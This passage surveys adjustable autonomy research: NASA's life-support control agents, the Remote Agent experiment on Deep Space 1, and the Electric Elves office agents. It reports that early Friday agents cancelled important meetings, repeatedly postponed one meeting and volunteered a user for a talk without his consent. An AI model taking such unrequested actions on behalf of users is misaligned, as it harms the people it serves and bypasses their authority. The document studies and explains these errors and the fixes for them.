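Malin and Schreckenghost used the Adjustable Autonomy Testbed, a simulated life-support plant, to try closer cooperation between the agent and its operators. Their demonstration involved a unit that removes carbon dioxide from the air. They connected 3T to Livingstone, a diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center that also flew on a spacecraft as part of the Remote Agent.

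Livingstone uses a model of the equipment in which each component has normal and fault states. It infers the most likely state of each component by comparing the expected effects of a command with sensor readings. For example, air should cool as it passes through a working heat exchanger. If the agent has commanded the exchanger on and the temperature does not drop, Livingstone infers that the exchanger is "unexpectedly off". The model of the blower also included an "unknown fault" state for problems the program could not identify.

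In the demonstration, either the blower or the heat exchanger turned off without a command. Livingstone detected the failure from the temperatures and notified the sequencer, which selected a recovery procedure. The sequencer turned the blower back on itself, but asked a person to turn the heat exchanger back on. In both cases, Livingstone then confirmed from the sensors that the fault was gone, and normal control resumed.

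Malin and Schreckenghost did not explain why the agent treated the two differently, but they listed telling the agent the state of the heat exchanger among the operator's tasks, which suggests that the software could not operate it directly. If so, the division depended on what the software could control, not on a judgement about risk. The agent still gave the operator a well-defined request and did not have to rely on the operator's report that the job was done. The operator could follow the recovery as it happened or read a log of it later. But all of this took place in a simulation, with faults that the designers had chosen and Livingstone could recognise.

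### What went wrong in the water test

The most damaging failures in the water test came from the computers and the network, and several happened at night. In spring 2000, while the team was still testing the first two subsystems, a power supply in one control computer began to fail. The processors reset, which set the pump speeds to zero. The microbes could survive only five or six hours without fresh waste water. The last check of the day was at about 11 pm. Staff found the colonies dead the next morning, and growing new ones took two weeks.

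The software ran normally for days after each restart, so the cause was not obvious. The water team first assigned people to watch it around the clock. After more resets, they disconnected both subsystems from the agent and ran them by hand, because they had decided that the controls were more likely to fail than the equipment. The control team replaced the power supply, but the water team waited two weeks before reconnecting the agent. They cancelled the night shifts only after another two weeks, when the agent detected a failed pump. Bonasso and colleagues concluded that people will accept automation only if it outlasts the hardware it controls.

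A later failure exposed a gap in 3T's design. About every six weeks, a corrupted data packet crashed the sequencer. Its unread messages accumulated until, after about an hour, the message server crashed, and the skill managers crashed too. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. On one occasion a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the beds that purify the water, and staff had to repack them by hand. On another, the reverse-osmosis unit drew air into its membranes, which ruined them.

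Cognizant failure had not helped, because each tier reported its failures to the tier above, and that tier had stopped. The engineers added a watchdog timer to each skill manager. If a skill manager received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it put its subsystem into a protected state, for example by turning off the heaters. Bonasso and colleagues reported that the timers protected the system from network failures for the rest of the test.

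Other problems developed slowly. All the software the team installed leaked memory, gradually using up what the computers had available, but this became apparent only after weeks of operation. Sensors and pumps wore out so gradually that the engineers needed about six months to learn to tell hardware faults from software faults. Operators of such a slow system get few chances to learn how it responds. Deciding how often to clean the reverse-osmosis membranes, for example, took over a week and a half of experiments, because each cycle lasted four and a half hours and the effect of a change was slow to appear.

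The engineers also learned to prepare for restarts. They began by having the sequencer record the state of the whole system every 30 seconds. After a power cut or a repair, the sequencer read the last record, checked the valves and pumps, and resumed each process partway through. Without the record, someone would have had to reconstruct by hand what every subsystem had been doing.

One problem during the test was a strong argument for more autonomy. Microbes in the biological processor slowly clogged its tubes, and staff cleared them by turning up the airflow in one tube at a time. As the growth thickened, staff had to come in at night and at weekends to do this, and tubes clogged when they forgot. The engineer in charge asked whether the top tier of 3T could take over. The control team wrote a scheduler that checked the pressure in every tube against its limit once an hour and cleared the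 tubes that needed it. Staff handed over the routine clearing but could still adjust the limits. Bonasso and colleagues judged that the processor would not have survived the second half of the test without the scheduler. Staff still had to help by hand near the end, when air alone could no longer clear some of the tubes.

### Telling engineers what the agent was doing

The agent worked with individual settings rather than the operating modes engineers thought in, and it used names such as "v0102" for what they called the blower valve. Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote interface software that translated the device names and gave combinations of settings recognisable labels, so that engineers could see which mode the system was in. The team kept these labels out of the control software because they had no use in automatic control.

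Cleaning the reverse-osmosis membranes shows why this was needed. The engineer in charge wanted to know how many times the membranes had been cleaned, but the agent's data recorded only that a pump was running in reverse at a third of its normal speed. Each cleaning lasted less than four minutes and the log took a reading every five, so cleanings were often missing from the log. The control team wrote a detector that recognised the pattern in the more frequent, unlogged readings and entered "yes" in the log.

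Later software summarised longer sequences of events. When the final stage of the water system went into its safe state, the summary listed three things in order: the flow of air and water stopped, the ultraviolet lamps went off, and either the air flow or the water pressure fell. An engineer could open any item to see the readings behind it. In one case from November 2004, the readings showed that the water pressure had fallen about seven minutes before the air flow did. The display also showed, in grey, events that could have occurred but had not, which reminded engineers of other ways the same shutdown could happen.

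To get such information to the right person, the team gave each engineer a personal software agent, or proxy, called Ariel after the spirit in *The Tempest*. The idea drew on Electric Elves, an earlier system of proxies for office workers. Three people shared responsibility for the water system. The "Prime" engineer handled problems first, the "Backup" handled them if the Prime could not, and a permanent Coordinator was the expert on the software. The Prime and Backup roles rotated weekly.

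Each proxy applied notification rules with two parts. A condition specified which events mattered to someone in that role, and a directive specified how soon to deliver the notice, how strongly it should draw attention, and whether to use the screen, email or a pager. For an urgent fault, the Prime's proxy might put a notice on the screen if the Prime was logged in and send a page otherwise, while the Backup's proxy would only log it. Engineers could add their own preferences, but these could not override the organisation's rules.

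*Helping Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 2003) describes a prototype in which the Prime had to acknowledge each repair task within a set time, or the planner would reassign it to the Backup. For less urgent work, the proxy inferred progress from indirect evidence. For example, if the Prime entered the water laboratory when a task was scheduled there, the proxy treated the task as begun. This spared people constant questions but risked recording work that nobody had started.

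Control engineers used the proxies from January 2004 to January 2005 while testing the final stage of the water system. Previously, the Prime had checked the system every three or four hours, so a fault could go unnoticed for that long. With the proxies, the Prime waited to be notified instead. Schreckenghost and colleagues reported that notification worked reliably once they had adjusted the rules, and that the engineers came to depend on it.

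The software selected the right person and the right level of urgency, but delivery by pager was unreliable. Engineers who had no other use for a pager forgot to carry it, replace its batteries or turn it on, and some important notices reached them as much as ten hours late. That delay was longer than the interval between the manual checks that the system had replaced. The team planned to try mobile phones.

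### Who may command what

Once several people could intervene in the same equipment, they could interfere with each other's work. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) described a service for allocating control authority. An engineer asks the proxy for permission to do a job. The service works out which parts of the system the job would affect and checks whether anyone else already has authority over them.

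Suppose that engineer *b* asks for authority over component *x*. Write Auth(*a*, *x*) for "*a* has authority over *x*", and Sub(*y*, *x*) for "*y* is a part of *x*". The service grants the request if and only if the following hold for every other agent *a* and every component *y*:

- ¬Auth(*a*, *x*): nobody else has authority over *x* itself.
- Sub(*y*, *x*) ⇒ ¬Auth(*a*, *y*): nobody else has authority over a part of *x*.
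- Sub(*x*, *y*) ⇒ ¬Auth(*a*, *y*): nobody else has authority over a larger system that contains *x*.

While one engineer has authority over the reverse-osmosis unit, a colleague can take authority over the evaporator but not the whole water system. A job that affects more than one subsystem locks everything. For example, replacing the reverse-osmosis membranes requires putting the neighbouring units into standby. Martin and colleagues acknowledged that this locking rule blocks some work that could safely be done at the same time, but they did not yet have models detailed enough to identify that work.

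The rule prevents conflicts between people, and the service also prevents conflicts between a person and the agent by reconfiguring the agent before work begins. For example, if an engineer wants to clear the tubes of the biological processor by hand, the service makes sure that water is flowing and has the agent suspend its automatic shutdowns. When some of the preparation is manual, the agent asks the engineer to do it and waits for confirmation. However, the agent did not have to request authority for its own actions, so a person could still unknowingly interrupt it during a critical operation, a problem Martin and colleagues intended to fix.

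The service could refuse permission but could do little to enforce the refusal. Passwords protected some commands, but anyone could walk up to the equipment and turn off a pump. An engineer whose request failed received a list of the conflicts and could then ask a colleague to release the equipment, or go ahead by hand knowing the risks. Martin and colleagues were wary of a stricter lock because it might keep someone from saving a life-support system in an emergency. They were still building a formal way to override a refusal, although a companion paper by Schreckenghost and colleagues from the same year described one as already present.

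The published plans for these tools were more ambitious than the working versions. The table shows how far the main parts, other than the air and water agents, had been developed by about 2005.

| Part | How far it had come |
|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis with Livingstone | Demonstrated on a simulated air system |
| Monitoring from offices and homes | In daily use during the water test |
| Commanding equipment from outside the laboratory | Left out of the 2001–2002 water test for security reasons |
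| Notification and event summaries | A year of use on real water equipment |
| Tracking people's tasks and locations | Working prototype |
| Allocating control authority | Implemented for four maintenance jobs, with little enforcement |
| Letting users define temporary alerts | Designed, but not in the 2003 prototype |
| Helping users return to interrupted work | Designed, but not in the 2003 prototype |

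### Awareness and practice

Schreckenghost and colleagues warned that supervisory monitoring involves people less in daily operations, so they may be less aware of what the system is doing and may lose their skill at handling faults because they rarely practice it. Bonasso and colleagues added that occasional users would forget how to work the displays and would no longer know what normal readings look like.

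Most of the tools address awareness. A summary or a well-timed notice can quickly inform someone who has been away. But Schreckenghost and colleagues also thought it useful for people to see typical performance, so that they could compare a fault with it. In the air and water tests, engineers gained that experience by checking the system three or four times a day. The later notification system made those checks unnecessary, which saved time but removed a routine way for engineers to become familiar with the equipment.

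Better displays do even less to maintain skill. Billings wanted pilots to stay involved in flying, and a life-support crew could similarly keep some of the control work or rehearse faults. The tests offer little evidence on how much practice people need, because the engineers on call for the water agent came from the team that had built it, and frequent equipment failures kept them in practice. The team also did not measure how quickly people's skills declined. An astronaut who had not written the software and had watched it run smoothly for a year would be much less prepared for a failure.

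Freed, Bonasso and colleagues (2005), in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, wrote that NASA mission planners mostly regarded intelligent control software as an unacceptable risk and did not use it on missions. Two years later, ground controllers still ran most of the International Space Station's life-support equipment by following standard written procedures. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2007), in *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures*, proposed encoding those procedures in a form that software could also execute, so that controllers could automate a familiar procedure gradually.

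## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: predicting a spacecraft that plans for itself

The engineers in NASA's water test could always walk up to the equipment and turn off a pump. The controllers of a deep-space probe have only a radio link, which is slow over such distances and sometimes unavailable. They usually decide in advance what the spacecraft will do and send it a sequence, which is a list of timed commands. Freed and colleagues described a change of direction in which one command turns a thruster on at a set time and another turns it off 2.3 seconds later.

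In May 1999, NASA tested a program called Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the previous October to try out 12 new technologies. Controllers gave the program a short list of goals, and it worked out the commands itself on board. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed Remote Agent together. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) is the development team's own account of the software and the flight.

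### Predictable actions and predictable outcomes

A sequence makes the spacecraft's actions easy to foresee because people wrote every one of them. But it achieves the intended result only if they also predicted the conditions correctly. If conditions differ too much from those predictions, the spacecraft abandons the sequence and enters a safe state, doing almost nothing until a new sequence arrives from Earth. This works well enough while a probe coasts between planets, because most of what changes then follows the laws of orbital motion.

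A goal specifies the result but not the actions needed to achieve it. For the same change of direction, the goal might be to keep the camera pointed at an asteroid while it takes pictures. The table compares the two methods in four situations.

| Situation | Timed sequence | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as expected | The thruster fires for 2.3 seconds and the camera points at the asteroid | The same |
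| The spacecraft has drifted | The thruster fires for 2.3 seconds and the camera misses, or the spacecraft goes into its safe state | The thruster fires for longer or shorter and the camera points at the asteroid |
| The camera already points at the asteroid | The thruster fires anyway and turns the camera away | The thruster does not fire |
| The thruster has failed | The spacecraft goes into its safe state | The software uses other thrusters or makes a new plan |

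When controllers send a goal, they can be more confident of getting the picture but less sure when, or whether, the thruster will fire. A scientist who wants the picture may not mind, but an engineer responsible for the camera's temperature needs to know how often the software will switch the camera on and off, which the goal doesn't specify.

On Deep Space 1, Remote Agent's plans switched the camera off after each use. When the project's managers analysed one of these plans in March 1999, they ruled out switching the camera off because they were concerned about thermal effects. The team therefore simulated a stuck camera switch for the whole experiment, so that the agent could never turn the camera off.

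The outcomes were also uncertain. Remote Agent could reject low-priority goals it had no time for, such as photographing some of the asteroids on its list. It also depended on an accurate model of the spacecraft and on finding a workable plan in the time available.

Bernard and colleagues argued that Remote Agent's behaviour was predictable "within an envelope", like that of the systems that already kept spacecraft pointing in the right direction. Those systems also respond to current conditions instead of direct commands, and engineers come to trust them through testing. The comparison is fair for a single turn of the spacecraft but less so for a plan covering several days, because one late activity can affect many others. Bernard and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet had a method for characterising what Remote Agent would do in new situations, which made it hard to specify the limits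 within which it would act correctly.

### From goals to commands

Remote Agent had four main parts. One of these, the mission manager, stored the goals, selected those for the next few days and passed them to the planner. For the experiment, the goals were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The planner turned the goals into a schedule of activities. Working out the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software. It then scheduled the pictures and added the turns needed to point the camera. It also applied rules about the spacecraft, such as taking no pictures while the engine was thrusting and allowing 2,416 watts for thrust. Each plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took the onboard computer 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

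The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands and checking that they had worked. Plans left some flexibility in when activities began and ended, so even a controller with a copy of the plan might not know exactly when the executive would issue a command.

The fourth part, mode identification and recovery, used Livingstone, the diagnosis program that NASA also tried on a simulated life-support plant. Livingstone recommended remedies as well as diagnosing faults. If the camera failed to turn on, for example, it could recommend repeating the command or resetting a device. The plan included enough spare time for small repairs, so the executive could usually continue with the plan afterwards.

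If every remedy failed, the executive discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into standby and requested a new plan that took the broken camera into account. A conventional probe would usually have waited for its controllers to solve the problem. Remote Agent could resume work without them, but its controllers could not know exactly what it would do next until the new plan was ready.

### Commanding and correcting the agent

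Dorais and colleagues, writing before the flight, listed four ways to control the probe:

1. Controllers direct everything from the ground with traditional sequences.
2. Controllers send sequences with conditions attached, and the agent carries them out and recovers from faults as needed.
3. The agent follows a plan while also carrying out some commands from the ground.
4. The agent makes and carries out its own plans with no help from the ground.

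Bernard and colleagues divided the range more finely, according to who wrote the plan. Controllers could write a complete plan and send it straight to the executive, or have the onboard planner check it first. They could also write part of a plan and let the planner fill in the rest, or send only goals. This let them choose how much they would know in advance about what the agent would do. The team intended to begin the experiment with a plan written on the ground and move to onboard planning once the project's managers were more confident.

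Controllers could also add an activity to the list of goals. The planner would check it against its model of the spacecraft and add any missing supporting activities. For example, if controllers added taking a picture, the planner would schedule the turn to point the camera. This made an intervention less likely to conflict with the rest of the plan. Controllers could instead run a low-level sequence that bypassed the planner's model, but then they had to check for conflicts themselves.

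The agent's information about the spacecraft could also become outdated. Controllers could correct it by updating Livingstone, for instance to show that a broken switch was working again. Livingstone sent the state of each component to the executive, which gave the planner the starting conditions for its next plan. A single correction could therefore reach all three parts, so controllers didn't have to edit separate records and risk making them inconsistent.

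Correcting the agent's models of the spacecraft was harder. The planner, the executive and Livingstone each had their own models, written by different teams, so knowledge of the camera or the engine was spread across all three. Even small changes required careful analysis and repeated tests. Sometimes the team left a model unchanged and adopted operating rules to avoid the situation it handled badly.

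Finally, either the controllers or the probe's existing fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command, leaving the conventional flight software in charge. Remote Agent's thresholds for responding to faults were slightly lower than the fault protection's, so it had the first chance to fix a problem. If it took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the problem itself.

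### Monitoring and forecasting on the ground

Remote Agent sent an average of only ten bits per second to Earth, reporting the start and end of each activity, the current diagnosis and the planner's progress. On the ground, one program listed these messages in plain text and another displayed the plan as a timeline. A third showed the spacecraft's components, coloured by condition, so that operators could see a fault at a glance.

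Many messages made sense only in combination with earlier ones. The timeline program could not handle missing messages, so it sometimes misreported how far the plan had progressed when some were lost during the flight. The developers had written it to debug the executive, not to support a live mission.

The team ran a copy of the planner on the ground to forecast the agent's behaviour. The copy let the spacecraft's controllers see the likely output of the planner, the part of Remote Agent they were least comfortable with. The team also compiled a file of expected commands and activities so that the right specialists could be on duty when they occurred.

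A fault could force the agent to make a new plan at almost any moment. In the final two-day version of the experiment, a new plan had 172,800 possible starting times, one for each second. The team could not test them all, so they identified 25 times at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests exposed two new bugs. The team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of starting times, and prepared procedures for that case.

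Controllers could learn from these tests what kinds of plan to expect, though not every detail. But the tests depended on the team knowing where the important boundaries lay. Earlier tests were based on the assumption that turns took at most 20 minutes. Some took more than an hour, which created difficult planning problems that those tests had missed.

### The flight in May 1999

The team first prepared two scenarios. In a 12-hour rehearsal, the agent would follow a plan written on the ground. In a six-day test, it would plan for itself, run the ion engine and respond to simulated faults, including a camera switch stuck on, a communications failure and a thruster valve stuck closed. The team replaced the six-day test with a two-day version after managers limited engine use to 12 hours. An unrelated problem then put the probe into its safe state on 6 May and used up much of the time set aside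 for the experiment. The managers agreed to skip the rehearsal.

The experiment began on the morning of 17 May. Almost at once, a graph of the planner's progress showed it abandoning partial plans and trying alternatives far more often than the copy on the ground had in a supposedly identical test. The developers were apprehensive, but the planner produced a correct plan. They later found that the two versions had used different lists of asteroids. Even for the developers, the correct plan did not immediately make up for the unexpected behaviour, and Bernard and colleagues admitted that their discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics.

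The agent responded to the simulated camera fault with a new plan, took its navigation pictures and started the ion engine. At around 7 am on 18 May, about 20 hours into the test, controllers realised that it had not turned the engine off when it should have. They could tell because they knew roughly when to expect the shutdown.

Telemetry indicated that the software was still running and otherwise healthy. Using the record of messages between its parts, the engineers ruled out a deliberate end to the plan and the loss of a single command. They concluded that the executive had stopped carrying out the plan for some reason nobody had anticipated. It could still accept low-level commands, which the engineers used to gather more information before stopping the experiment. The spacecraft never appeared to be in danger.

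By late afternoon the team had found the cause. The executive ran several threads, or streams of instructions, at the same time. One section of its code did not prevent two threads from interfering with each other. If they reached it in the wrong order, each would wait indefinitely for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. Nicola Muscettola, a member of the team, told McHale, a trade journalist, that the bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

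Remote Agent's fault recovery was little help here because the executive, which had to request and carry out repairs, had stopped. The water agent had shown a similar weakness when its sequencer crashed.

The team wrote a correction and, within about ten hours, designed and tested a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The managers approved the scenario but refused to install the correction because it had not been tested enough. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours, and they preferred that known risk to the less certain effects of a new change. The team prepared a procedure in case the deadlock did recur.

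Remote Agent's use of goals made this quick recovery easier. Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of its development at Ames, told McHale that a ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan. Controllers could therefore redirect the agent easily between runs, although they had been unable to resume the first plan after the deadlock.

The second run, on 21 May, included three simulated faults. In one type of test, the agent had to distinguish a faulty device from a faulty sensor. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compared this to working out whether a warning light indicates a bad engine or a bad sensor. The last fault was a thruster that would not fire. Remote Agent could not tell which of two valves was stuck, but switching to a different set of thrusters would solve the problem in either case.

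A real fault also occurred when a message about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, leaving the agent with a wrong record of the engine's state. Sending such readings repeatedly would have prevented this, but the team had left that out of the experiment. The error was harmless, but in another situation it could have led the agent to choose the wrong actions for a good goal, and controllers who trusted its reports would have had the same wrong information.

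The team estimated that it had met 70% of its objectives in the first run, and it met the rest in the second. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities such as planning on board, recovering from faults and accepting new goals, so the team could meet them all despite the deadlock. The flight showed that the technology could work on a real spacecraft, but it was much too short to establish how reliable the software would be over a mission of several years.

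### Earning the trust of mission managers

NASA originally intended Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1 for the whole mission, but reduced this to partial control during a period when little could go wrong. According to Freed and colleagues, even this limited use was exceptional, and mission managers had several good reasons to be wary. The software's decisions are hard to inspect, and much of it began as research, which rewards new ideas more than dependable code. Its developers also cannot test it in space as thoroughly as manufacturers test an airliner's automation in the air. If faults emerge later in an airliner, pilots can usually take over or cut the flight short.

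One remedy was to make the agent's behaviour easier to understand. Remote Agent kept its general reasoning methods separate from its models of the spacecraft, so specialists could examine a rule about the engine without reading the planning code. On Deep Space 1, however, software researchers wrote the models after consulting the spacecraft's engineers, and needed many attempts to get them right. Freed and colleagues wanted the engineers to write the models themselves, in notations they already used.

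Readable rules make errors easier to find, but they do not necessarily make a plan easy to predict. Bernard and colleagues found that parts of a model could interact unexpectedly, sometimes because the people who wrote them had made conflicting assumptions they had not written down. They nevertheless argued that people should not expect complete predictability, and could build confidence in an agent from confidence in its individual behaviours. The unfamiliar set of asteroids supports this argument, since the planner had handled each type of picture before. The deadlock is a counterexample, because it arose from the timing of two threads, and testing either thread alone would not have revealed it.

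Better testing methods, such as model checking, could find such errors. In model checking, a program systematically explores the possible states of a piece of software, including rare orders of events. Before the flight, researchers had used it on a different part of the executive and found several timing errors that ordinary tests had missed. One had the same form as the error that later stopped the agent in space. Freed and colleagues thought a cheaper, more automated version of the technique would very likely have caught the in-flight error too.

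Freed and colleagues also proposed giving software more freedom in small steps. Mission managers might first let it adjust the timing of commands, then change their order, then choose between methods, and eventually decide which goals to pursue. Freed and colleagues acknowledged that each step would make the agent less predictable as well as more adaptable. They warned that the early steps might not save any money, which makes it harder to persuade mission managers to take them.

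They considered a long record of use, preferably in several applications, perhaps the most effective source of trust. It gives developers time to find faults and operators time to learn what the software does. The water agent had earned its operators' trust this way, but it ran on the ground, where staff could repair the damage when it failed. Space missions offer fewer such opportunities, because managers who insist on proven software will not fly new software long enough for it to build a record. One way around this is to wait until there is less to lose, as the managers of NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite did when they allowed an autonomous control program on board after its main mission was complete.

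## Electric Elves: calculating when an agent should hand a decision to a person

In NASA's projects, people mostly decided how much an agent did alone. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using Electric Elves, a system of agents that did office chores and decided case by case whether to act or ask a person. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) explained how the system worked and how it performed over seven months of daily use in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*.

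Each member of the group had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. NASA's proxies for control engineers later followed the same pattern. If a user was running late, Friday could postpone the meeting and notify the other users' agents. It could also order lunch or volunteer its user for a research talk. It tracked its user's location, partly by GPS, and could send questions to a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone.

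Users generally knew better than Friday whether they would make it to a meeting. But its questions interrupted them, and they did not always answer. While Friday waited for a reply, other people might already be sitting in the meeting room.

### The first version and its mistakes

The first version of Friday used a program called C4.5 to learn decision trees from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions about a situation that leads to a choice. Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each decision, then asked its user what to do and whether it should handle such cases alone in future. It used the answers to learn one tree for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to ask.

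Early tests were promising, but when the second tree led Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and so did the other people at the meeting. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without a reply. This helped, but the agents made serious mistakes once they were running around the clock. The table lists four of these mistakes and the later version's remedies.

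| Mistake | Cause | Remedy in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | Generalised too far from its examples | Count the high cost of a wrong cancellation, and ask first |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit forced a choice | Postpone the meeting to allow more time for a reply |
| Postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | Ignored the nuisance to everyone else | Plan ahead and make one longer postponement |
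| Volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give | Generalised too far, and the time limit forced a choice | Allow more time for a reply or for better information |

If a user didn't answer within five minutes, the decision went back to Friday, which had learned to ask in such cases and usually had little more information than before. Users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, but an hour on a handheld computer. If replies arrive at random at those average rates, about 63% of questions to a workstation get an answer within five minutes, but only 8% of those to a handheld do, so Friday would make most of the decisions itself when the user was away from the office.

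Earlier methods had not dealt with this problem because they assumed a prompt answer. Horvitz's scheduling program, for example, compared the expected benefits of acting, doing nothing and asking. The assumption is reasonable when the user is at the keyboard and nobody else is waiting, but Electric Elves needed a plan for when the user did not reply.

### A model of handing over and taking back

Scerri and colleagues called such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent follows a sequence of actions until someone makes the decision. Some actions give control of the decision to a person or an agent, possibly with a time limit. Others change the arrangements with the rest of the team, usually to gain time, for example by postponing a meeting. With H for the human user, A for the agent and D for a delay, H(5)A means "ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide alone", and HDHA means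 "ask, postpone the meeting, keep asking, then decide alone".

Four things determine how good a strategy is:

- Decision quality, *Q*, is the expected value of a decision by the user (*Q*ᴴ) or the agent (*Q*ᴬ). It takes into account both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.
- The reply distribution, *p*(*t*), describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment *t*.
- The waiting cost, *W*(*t*), is the harm to the team if nobody has decided by time *t*.
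- A delay has a price, and it moves the team back to an earlier and cheaper point on the waiting-cost curve.

A decision at time *t* is worth its quality minus the waiting cost up to then. For the strategy of asking the user and deciding alone at time *T*, the expected value is

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ᴴ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ᴬ − *W*(*T*)],

where *S*(*T*) is the probability that no reply has arrived by time *T*. The first term covers the cases in which the user answers in time, and the second covers the rest. Both qualities can also vary with time, for instance if the agent learns more as the meeting approaches.

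The following example is ours, not the paper's. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The user's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so *p*(*t*) = 0.1e^(−0.1*t*), and waiting *t* minutes reduces the value of the outcome by 0.02*t*².

1. If the agent decides at once, there is no waiting cost and the result is 6.
2. If it waits indefinitely, it always gets the decision worth 10. The average of *t*² for such replies is 2 × 10² = 200, so the average waiting cost is 0.02 × 200 = 4. The result is 10 − 4 = 6, no better than deciding at once.
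3. If it asks and then decides alone after 10 minutes, the user answers in time with probability 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.632. This contributes 10 × 0.632 = 6.32, less 0.32 for the waiting in those cases, or 6.00. With probability 0.368 no reply comes, and the agent's decision is then worth 6 − 0.02 × 10² = 4. This contributes 0.368 × 4 ≈ 1.47. The total is about 7.47.

Ten minutes is also the best time limit. The user's decision is worth 4 points more than the agent's, and waiting another minute offers roughly a 0.1 chance of getting it, for an expected gain of 0.4. The waiting cost rises by about 0.04*t* per minute, which reaches 0.4 at *t* = 10. With these numbers the formula simplifies to EU(*T*) = 6 + 0.4*T*e^(−*T*/10), so a limit of 5 minutes yields 7.21 and a limit of 20 minutes yields 7.08. The agent can therefore misjudge the best moment by several minutes and still do much better than with either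 of the simple strategies.

The advantage of taking control back depends on the penalty for waiting accelerating. If the penalty were a steady 0.2 points per minute, waiting another minute would always be worthwhile, and the agent should wait indefinitely for an expected 8 points. At a steady 0.5 points per minute, it should decide at once. Scerri and colleagues showed that, in general, an agent that has handed over a decision has no reason to take it back if the penalty for waiting does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant.

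### Buying time

A delay can improve the result further. Suppose the agent in the example has waited 10 minutes without a reply and can postpone the meeting by 10 minutes for a penalty of 0.5. Deciding now yields 4. Postponing returns the waiting penalty to the start of its curve, so the agent can wait another 10 minutes for a reply, with an expected result of 7.47 − 2 − 0.5 = 4.97. Adding this step raises the value of the whole strategy from 7.47 to about 7.83.

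But the same comparison applies every 10 minutes. If every delay counted as equally annoying, the agent would keep postponing for as long as the user stayed silent, much as the early version of Friday did when it postponed almost 50 times. Scerri and colleagues treated each further delay as more annoying than the last, and effectively prohibited a fourth. They also showed that a delay is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who is very unlikely to answer will probably not use the extra time, and one who answers quickly does not need it.

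The Electric Elves researchers proved that no single strategy is best in every situation and that no fixed number of delays is always right. The agent therefore had to choose a strategy for each situation. It asked the user because the user's judgement was often better than its own. The same consideration appears in later formal work on when an agent should accept being switched off.

### Choosing with a Markov decision process

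Friday made the choice with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. The designer lists the possible states and the actions available in each, and gives every action a reward or cost and the probabilities of the states that may follow. An algorithm called value iteration repeatedly estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each state onwards, until it has found the best action for every state. The result is a policy, in effect a large table in which the agent looks up what to do.

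For a meeting, the state included the user's location, the time relative to the meeting, the time originally scheduled and any reply from the user. Because the designers divided time finely, each meeting had about 2,800 states. Friday could ask its user, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that its user would or would not attend. It gained reward if the meeting took place, and more if its user was there. It lost reward for keeping people waiting, for postponing, and for asking, and it lost more for asking by a message to a phone than by a dialog box on a workstation.

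The policy produced strategies that no one had written out. In one sequence, Friday asked its user, waited when no answer came, and then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes. If the user left the office in the meantime, Friday looked up a different state in the policy and might switch strategies.

The designers had only rough estimates of these probabilities and rewards, and users sometimes knew better, so users could add constraints that prohibited or required particular states or actions. Some users prohibited moving a meeting to lunchtime, for example, and some required Friday to ask them in certain situations. The algorithm put prohibitions ahead of expected reward and ruled out any action that might later lead to a prohibited state. A user who prohibited lunchtime meetings could therefore count on Friday never to schedule one if there was any way to avoid it.

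### Seven months of use

About ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half of their meetings were postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes alone. People made the rest, so they still intervened often.

The agents also held auctions to choose speakers for seven research talks. Each user's Friday agent bid by stating whether the user was able and willing to speak. An agent picked the speaker for five talks, and a person picked the other two speakers in unusual circumstances, such as a visitor's first talk. One auction closed with bids from only four of the nine possible speakers.

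Scerri and colleagues reported that the new version never repeated any of the four serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings, and they ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop commented on it. This is encouraging evidence from real use, but Scerri and colleagues had built the system, used it themselves, and had no comparison group. They also acknowledged that they could not tell whether Friday's decisions were the best possible.

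Some users felt they had lost privacy because Friday posted their location on a web page. Some also began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. They had learned to anticipate this mistake, but they avoided it by changing their own behaviour.

### What the calculations predicted

The researchers also calculated the expected value, in arbitrary units, of simple strategies for typical meetings, assuming that the user stayed in one place.

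| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
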